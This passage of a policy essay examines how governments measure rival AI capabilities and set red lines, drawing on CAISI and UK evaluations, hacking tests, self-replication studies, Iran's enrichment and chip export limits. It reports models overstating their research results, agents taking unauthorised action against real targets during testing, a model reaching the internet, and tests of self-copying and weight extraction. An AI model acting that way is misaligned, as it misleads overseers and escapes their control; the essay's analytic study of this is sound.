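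Chinese testing is also hard to follow from abroad because companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab48. The companies may test much more than they publish. China's official AI safety framework, updated that September, recognises that models might deceive evaluators and hide their abilities.

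### How CAISI measured Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the clearest example of one government measuring a rival's AI. CAISI did not need to spy to produce them, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier.

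CAISI (2026) used nine tests in five fields and committed to them in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. To combine the scores, it gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

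CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varied greatly between fields:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
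| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| A school mathematics contest | 100% | 97% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model performed as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI's tests included private tasks, on which the model did worse. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not. An American official who read only DeepSeek's figures might have concluded that China had nearly caught up.

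*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the measure. On one test of turning software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best downloadable model. But it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest American models managed on 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. However, K3 did complete all the steps once, and it was released only three months after Mythos Preview, the first model to do so.

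The UK institute put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind on hacking, while a CNAS report, translated in Huxiu, put Chinese AI three to twelve months behind. Models are improving fast enough to make these differences large. In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that doubling rate, the six-month difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's would mean tasks about 2.4 times as long.

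A measurement also goes out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one public index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CNAS wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, but the assessment of K3 took a week.

### Britain's hacking tests and the "Critical" rating

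The UK institute's 2026 results show how fast a model can go from failing a test to passing it every time. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute's hardest test, Zero Energy, uses a better-protected network in which the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

| Results published | Model | Test | Complete successes |
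|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

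The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing to gain control of the network's research systems without human help.

The conditions were easier than an attacker would face at a well-run company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. It had also disabled a standard Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error let the models start with more access than intended, although they had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and, unlike most modern company networks, used no cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre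 called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met its Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

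UK AISI said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are good evidence for the part of OpenAI's definition about inventing and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. They are weaker evidence about "many" real critical systems, since they come from one simulated network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular also reported a large improvement, from 17% to 39% on its hard challenges, but Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's most difficult category.

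Testing can also cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent. The UK institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. A foreign victim of such an incident would have some reason to suspect the British government, since the attack would come from its computers.

### Whether AI can do AI research

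Automated AI research is harder to test than hacking because a hacking test can check whether the attacker controls the network, while research has no equally clear point of success. A good research test also needs a discovery that humans have made and the model has never seen.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built such a test for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they didn't know about, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done.

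Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from memory. Once a discovery is public, it is much less useful for testing later models, so evaluators need a steady supply of unpublished ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that the two models could have replaced human researchers in October, but they cover only one problem. A model may be poor at inventing methods and still greatly speed up a lab's work by writing code and running experiments. Epoch AI's percentage also doesn't correspond to any published threshold. If a future model achieved 60% of the human gain, one government might conclude that it was a capable assistant, while the other might conclude that an intelligence recursion had started. A foreign agency that had stolen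 only the models' optimistic write-ups would be more likely to raise a false alarm.

### The self-replication dispute

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed a red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes their tests of two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers gave each model software for planning and running commands on a computer that held the model's own files, and told it to copy itself. They counted a trial as a success if the model got a separate, working copy running without human help. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

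A 2025 follow-up reported self-replication in 11 of 32 systems, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers noted that leading companies had rated their own models as low-risk for self-replication. They were right that the effort put into testing matters, since a model with better supporting software may do things that the developer's tests missed.

The definition of self-replication was weak because a model could meet it by copying files that were already available and starting a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. To spread out of control, a model would have to get its weights out of a secured system, obtain computing power elsewhere, pay for it, and avoid being shut down. RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, tested these abilities separately with 86 tasks. The best of the five models tested did well on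 many of them, including renting computers and extracting weights from simple security setups. However, the models struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running, and the institute concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Three months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models against its own framework. It put most of them in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in the yellow zone, and found none past the red line. Another institution in the same city had reached the opposite conclusion, largely because the two meant different things by self-replication.

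Even the Fudan result would not clearly cross the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. That red line covers only copying without human approval, and in the main Fudan experiment, humans asked for the copy. If a government had promised to retaliate against any state whose AI could self-replicate, it would have had to decide whether a laboratory exercise with two freely available models counted.

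### What a rival can see from outside

Most of these evaluators had the developer's cooperation or a copy of the model, but a responding state worried about a secret project has neither. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on each country watching the other's progress, and that neither can do this well enough.

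Arnold's first reason is that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but unreliable signs of progress. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Conversely, a new algorithm could bring a breakthrough without any visible construction. He also argues that progress may come faster than spies can report it, and that research spread over many labs and sites gives them too much to cover. Finally, spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can see how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods.

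Decentralisation may matter less than Arnold suggests, because the largest training runs still need enormous data centres. But there is already a real example to support his argument that governments might watch the wrong things.

#### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower cost. A week later, the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The Cipher Brief, which Arnold quotes, reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. It inferred that American intelligence agencies had given no real warning.

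Training compute would not have given much warning either. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

But DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published a detailed report on V3 in December. The surprise was largely a failure to notice or believe public information, which better spying would not have fixed. Some of the alarm was also exaggerated. The widely repeated training cost of about $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research and the price of the chips.

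#### Models that nobody outside has tested

CAISI's eight-month figure compares released models. Suppose American labs keep a new model to themselves for one month before release and Chinese labs keep theirs for five. The real gap would then be four months, and Washington could not see this from the public models. If the delays were reversed, the real gap would be twelve months.

Astra is a partial exception, since OpenAI announced before release that it might be Critical. But Chinese evaluators could not examine the model to check this. After the release, they could test only the public version, whose safeguards are supposed to block harmful hacking. If they judged American capability by their results, they could miss a threshold crossing that the UK institute could detect by testing the model with the safeguards off.

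Secrecy can also produce false alarms. A lab that releases nothing for six months may have had a failed training run, a shortage of chips or a model it considers too dangerous to sell. Analysts in Beijing might be unable to tell which, and one who had underestimated the last model might assume the next one is dangerous.

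## Whether a stated line prevents accidents or invites testing

A government can use evaluations to judge roughly how capable a rival's AI is, but not how the rival will behave once it knows the limit. The rival might stay well short of the line, or it might go right up to it and look for a way round. No state is known to have enforced a red line against another state's AI, so the closest evidence comes from Iran's nuclear programme, American limits on chip exports, laboratory games about shared disasters, and AI companies that reached thresholds they had set themselves.

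### Netanyahu's line at the United Nations

On 27 September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. The cartoon showed three stages of uranium enrichment, and he drew a red line just before the end of the second, enrichment to 20%. He expected Iran to finish that stage by the following spring or summer. According to a United Nations summary, he said that "red lines prevent war" and predicted that Iran would back down when it faced a clear one.

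The drawing had no figure in kilograms, so analysts worked out their own. *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* (Allison, 2013) put the limit at 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. An article from JCFA, an Israeli think tank, used 225 kg.

Fourteen months after the speech, Iran had about 196 kg in the gas form that centrifuges use, according to the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA (2013). That month, Iran agreed in an interim deal to get rid of the whole stock. Iran Watch (2014) reports that it did so and stopped enriching above 5% at its declared sites.

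Iran stayed below Netanyahu's line and Israel didn't attack, but Iran's restraint began before his speech. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) pointed out that the stock had already shrunk slightly between May and August, because Iran was turning much of its 20% uranium into oxide for reactor fuel. JCFA estimated that without that conversion, Iran would have had enough for a bomb by the end of October 2012. Sanctions, earlier Israeli threats or a real need for fuel may have influenced the decision. The speech came too late to explain it, but may have helped to keep the stock low afterwards.

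People also disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line, even though inspectors were visiting the declared plants and publishing the weights. In spring 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said it had, but Netanyahu denied it, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, thought Iran might have as much as 280 kg, the Washington Institute reported. He also warned that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas, perhaps without outsiders noticing. Netanyahu had a reason to prefer the lower count, because the higher one would have obliged him to act or back down.

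The line also covered only one kind of uranium. In November 2013 Iran had more than 7,000 kg enriched to 5% or less, which the line didn't cover. Iran could do most of the enrichment work for a bomb without crossing the line, as Pakistan could under Reagan's 5% limit.

Israel and the United States drew different lines for Iran. According to Hymans and Gratias, Netanyahu's position was that Iran must not have the capability to build a nuclear weapon, while President Obama's was that it must not have the weapon. A programme that satisfied the United States could therefore still provoke Israel. An AI developer might likewise stay within one foreign government's limit and cross another's.

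### Iran's climb to 60%

In 2018 the United States left the broader nuclear agreement that had followed the interim deal. Iran resumed enriching to 20% in 2021, and then went to 60%. It announced the second increase days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, for which it blamed Israel. This gives reason to doubt that early sabotage will make a rival draw back, although Iran may have been planning to go to 60% anyway.

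By May 2024 Iran had about 750 kg of 20% uranium, roughly three times the limit Allison had inferred from the cartoon, and Israel still hadn't bombed its nuclear plants. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) finds such delay typical. Governments hope more information will settle their doubts, and fear an air strike would only postpone a bomb while making the other side more determined to build one.

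Attention shifted to 90% enrichment, the usual level for weapons. Eric Brewer, a former White House official, and Nicholas Miller proposed that the United States make this its red line. According to Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, Israeli officials indicated in June 2023 that Iran knew enriching to 90% would cross Israel's red line. The 90% line had an advantage over the 2012 line because moving to weapons grade is a distinct step that inspectors can detect in samples. But it still allowed enrichment to 60%, by which point, Noronha writes, Iran had already done about 95% of the work of reaching 90%.

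Noronha distinguishes vertical escalation, meaning higher purity, from horizontal escalation, meaning more material at the same purity. He judged in 2024 that Iran had little room for the first without risking an attack, but plenty for the second. Iran used that room:

| Date | Iran's stock of 60% uranium |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 142 kg |
| February 2025 | 275 kg |
| May 2025 | 409 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 441 kg |

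Iran's stock of enriched uranium tripled in about a year while its declared purity stayed the same. A country might do this if it believed that anything short of 90% would be tolerated, but War on the Rocks suggests that Iran wanted to press Washington into returning to the old agreement or offering a new one. Iran might have built up the same stock even if nobody had mentioned 90%.

Working near a limit also makes accidents more likely. In early 2023 inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to about 84%, and Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation in its centrifuges. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, says the amounts were very small and links them to how Iran had connected the centrifuges. Nobody attacked, and inspectors were there to take more samples and ask questions, which an AI lab's foreign rival usually can't do.

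Private warnings may have had some effect. Western officials told Iran that its growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% worried them, and between January and March 2024 Iran reduced the stock for the first time. Brewer calls the reduction minor and notes that American air strikes on Iran's allies that winter may also have contributed.

### Whether staying below the line protected Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined. The strikes lasted until 24 June, according to the IAEA (2025). Nobody had shown that Iran was enriching uranium to 90%. In March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

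Just Security's *Why War?* argues that Israeli and American analysts had much the same facts but read Iran's intentions differently. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, dismissed the point that Iran's leader had not ordered a bomb, likening it to saying that a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field didn't intend to score. By that reasoning, stopping just short of a line is evidence of a plan to cross it.

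Iran may also have crossed a limit that wasn't defined by a number. From about March 2024, its scientists were doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that could help build a bomb. American officials did not consider this a revived weapons programme, but Brewer calls the work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. Israel also expected Iran's arsenal of about 2,500 ballistic missiles to grow to 8,000 within two years.

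Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. His account suggests that changes outside the nuclear programme mattered at least as much. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Brewer thinks Israel left the enrichment plants alone when it struck Iran in October 2024 mainly because the Biden administration urged restraint. President Trump was willing to let an attack go ahead. These changes explain the timing of the attack better than any numerical line does, since Iran had passed the 2012 limit years earlier.

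Levite and Dalton define a nuclear threshold state as one that could acquire a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Stopping there is attractive because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not clearly forbid it, leaders can put off a hard decision, and other countries may offer rewards for going no further. But outsiders may mistake a state that has stopped for one that is only pausing on the way to a bomb. The closer the state gets to a bomb, the more their judgement depends on what they think its leaders intend.

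Japan shows that being close to a bomb does not by itself provoke an attack. Levite and Dalton say it has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet nobody threatens to bomb its plants. Japan accepts inspections, has long renounced nuclear weapons and is an American ally. The United States and China trust each other far less than the United States trusts Japan, but each could retaliate against an attack much more severely than Iran could.

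#### The attack of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main sites.

The line had also moved, with Trump now demanding no enrichment at all. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran had crossed this "zero-enrichment" red line. Iran's foreign minister said the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment in that month's Geneva talks. Stopping at a limit gives a country little protection if its rival later tightens the limit to rule out what the country has already done.

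Enrichment may not have been the main issue by then. Trump also called for a change of government in Tehran. *Israel and the US strike Iran* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) blames Iran's leaders for the attack, but says that protests inside the country gave the attackers their immediate opportunity. If the attackers mainly wanted a different government, no limit on enrichment would have satisfied them. Chinese leaders who suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to contain China could likewise conclude that accepting any limit Washington proposed would not satisfy it.

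Iran's own threats did not protect it either. Various officials said Iran might build a bomb if Israel struck Iranian soil, threatened its nuclear sites or endangered the state's existence. By early 2025, Brewer writes, Israel had done nearly all of these things except threaten the state's survival, and Iran had not built a bomb.

The attacks also destroyed much of the world's ability to check whether Iran had crossed the line. Inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026 they still could not find or verify the 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran International reports the analyst Michael Eisenstadt's view that the 2025 strikes could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb or make continued hedging more attractive. A government that bombed a rival's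 data centre might similarly lose its inspectors and its incident channel when it most wanted to know what had survived.

Iran's nuclear program resembles the AI case in that progress was gradual, the technology had civilian uses and much depended on guesses about intentions. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and AI ability is much harder to measure, so a line on automated research would probably cause more argument than the line on Iran's uranium did.

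### Chips designed to fit under a limit

American export controls show more directly how a capable organisation behaves when it knows exactly where a limit is. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that passed both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

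Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16, or 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so lowering one figure was enough to avoid the requirement. Nvidia later made the same change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

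The government closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, a chip's processing score divided by its area. Nvidia designed new products around the new figures:

| Rule | Limit | Nvidia's product for China | Its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 600 gigabytes a second | A800, H800 | 400 |
| 2023, gaming chips | Score of 4,800 | RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 |
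| 2023, data-centre chips as dense as the H20 | Score of 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 |

The two later products came within about 2% of the limit, much as the simple bargaining model predicts when the line is known. The score did not include memory speed, which is useful for running a trained model. The H20 computed far more slowly than the H100 but could read its memory faster.

In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia then took a charge of about $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to chips with performance scores up to 21,000, if their memory speed was also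 below a limit. These included the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

DeepSeek says it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed those chips to comply with the first rule, which was meant to hold Chinese AI back. The gap in that rule therefore contributed to the surprise at R1 in January 2025.

The rule's precision prevented accidental violations, because Nvidia could calculate a chip's score before making it, and customers and officials could check the same number. But it also let Nvidia give up as little performance as possible while staying within the law, and it didn't stop people who intended to break the rule. CNAS has estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

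A state testing a rival's red line would take a much greater risk than Nvidia did. Nvidia's conduct was legal, and the worst it could expect was a new rule and lost sales. It might have left a wider margin if the penalty for misjudging the limit had been an attack on its factories. Regulators can also correct a badly drawn limit by publishing another one, but a government that changes its red line has to persuade a suspicious rival that the change isn't a trick. The largest difference is that Nvidia controls how fast its chips exchange data, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

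### Games with a hidden threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied climate cooperation with a game in which groups had to avoid a disaster. Ten players each received money and 20 tokens to contribute to a common pool or exchange for cash. If the group contributed too few tokens, everyone lost a large sum. Before playing, members could suggest a group target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

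In one version the players knew that they had to contribute 150 of the 200 tokens. In another they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and it was drawn at random after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew exactly how much a disaster would cost them.

Most groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nearly all failed, and most contributed less than 100. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. This fits the earlier argument that it is safer to leave the consequences of crossing a line vague than to hide where the line is.

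A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a token costs its owner $1 and a disaster costs each of ten players $15. If the threshold is 150 and the others have contributed 149, the last token saves its owner $15, so contributing it is an easy choice. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 tokens, one more token lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth $1.50 to the group, which is more than the token costs, but only 15 cents to the owner, who would lose money by contributing it.

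In this example, contributing becomes worthwhile for each player once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 tokens. If the range is 10 tokens, each token contributed lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth $1.50 to the player who gives it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) reports that Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in 2014 and found that cooperation was sensitive to whether the uncertainty fell below a critical level. So people may not need to know a threshold exactly, but a slightly better estimate may not help if the range is still too wide.

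The experiments apply best to the danger that humans lose control of AI. No government chooses the point at which that would happen, and everyone could suffer if it did. A lab that slows down bears all the losses from doing so, while its competitors share the benefit. A better estimate of where the danger begins could therefore help companies and governments hold back together. According to the same 2026 paper, misinformation can also create uncertainty about a threshold, so anyone who wanted to prevent such restraint might try to confuse people about where the danger begins.

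The experiments are much weaker evidence about a rival's red line. A natural threshold involves no bluffing and can't be moved by persuasion, whereas a rival can hide its tolerance, misstate it or change it after a conversation. The players also shared an interest in avoiding the disaster, but an advancing state may gain from the development that its rival wants to stop. Decisions made over a few hours in a laboratory, with small sums at stake, are also a limited guide to how governments decide.

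Even the successful groups treated the known threshold as a target, in that they had no reason to contribute more than 150 tokens. This was harmless because 150 tokens was exactly enough to prevent disaster. A limit that negotiators choose for AI would probably not match the danger so precisely.

### AI companies at their own thresholds

Companies have now reached several of the capability thresholds they wrote when their models were weaker. They generally carried out the required response when it was manageable, as Anthropic did by adding safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But about a week before announcing those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would have to meet, excluding some insiders with sophisticated means of stealing a model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before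 it applied.

A company gives up much more by pausing, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

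In the same article, Chris Painter of METR agreed that more open reporting was valuable but worried that without fixed thresholds that could trigger a halt, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that set off an alarm. The Next Web reported that a November statement organised by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that its organisers cited the abandoned commitment.

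Anthropic's reasons are serious, but competition was already intense when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it would have been most useful, with dangerous abilities approaching and rivals close behind. A foreign government would have been unwise to rely on it, however clearly it was worded.

OpenAI paused twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning while it rewrote its safety rules, Axios reported. In September it released GPT-6 Astra despite having rated it Critical, its highest level, for hacking, so that level set conditions for continuing rather than requiring a stop.

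The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and keeps testing whether they can get out. It also requires a written safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

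OpenAI could reasonably say that rules from April 2025 no longer suited its models, and that it stopped work when something went wrong. Its critics can reply that several of these protections came only after a failure. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside testing of its monitoring system began that summer. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

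It may matter that an incident caused the broader pause. Managers can debate for weeks whether a model's help is "meaningful" or a speed-up "substantial", but they can establish much more quickly whether a model reached the internet. Two pauses at one company are too few to prove this, and both were short.

A company enforces its thresholds only on itself, so its conduct is better evidence of how states that draw red lines will behave than of how states that approach them will. A state that has promised to respond when a line is crossed may find, as Anthropic did, that keeping its word means giving up more than it expected when it made the promise.

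### When a clear line helps and when it becomes a target

A clear line is most likely to prevent accidents when the side approaching it can tell beforehand whether an act would cross it. Nvidia could tell, but an AI lab that must avoid a fivefold speed-up in research can't, because it would measure the speed-up only after months of faster work. The lab could much more easily obey a rule that no AI system may start training its successor without a named person's approval. It could build the rule into the software that allocates its chips, and an inspector could examine the records.

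That line would still invite labs to stay just within the limit, as happened with the H20. A lab could automate everything except the approval and give one tired employee a hundred requests a day. It would comply with the rule while its research ran almost as fast as it would with no human oversight. A line becomes mainly a target when a rival can get nearly all the benefit, and create nearly all the danger, while staying just below it. Iran was in that position when it enriched uranium to 60%, below a line at 90%.

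Noronha proposes making the public line firm but not too precise, so that it doesn't seem to permit everything below it, and keeping more exact lines in private. The private lines would remind leaders what they considered unacceptable before they got used to it. This might work against a government looking for loopholes. It would do less for a company that wants to comply and needs to know how, and AI development involves both.

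A graded scheme may be better at both preventing accidents and discouraging testing. If lesser duties, such as notices and visits, began well before the final line, a lab would gain less by going right up to it, because the rival would know and have time to object. Some labs would game the earlier thresholds too, but stopping just short of a notice requirement would do little harm.

A clear line also restrains a rival only if the state that drew it is willing to tolerate activity that stays within it, even when that activity comes uncomfortably close. Iran's leaders could conclude from the events of 2025 and 2026 that stopping short of the line had gained them little. If China's leaders expected the United States to sabotage a lab that had kept to the limit, they would have less reason to hold the lab back and more reason to speed up its work or hide it.
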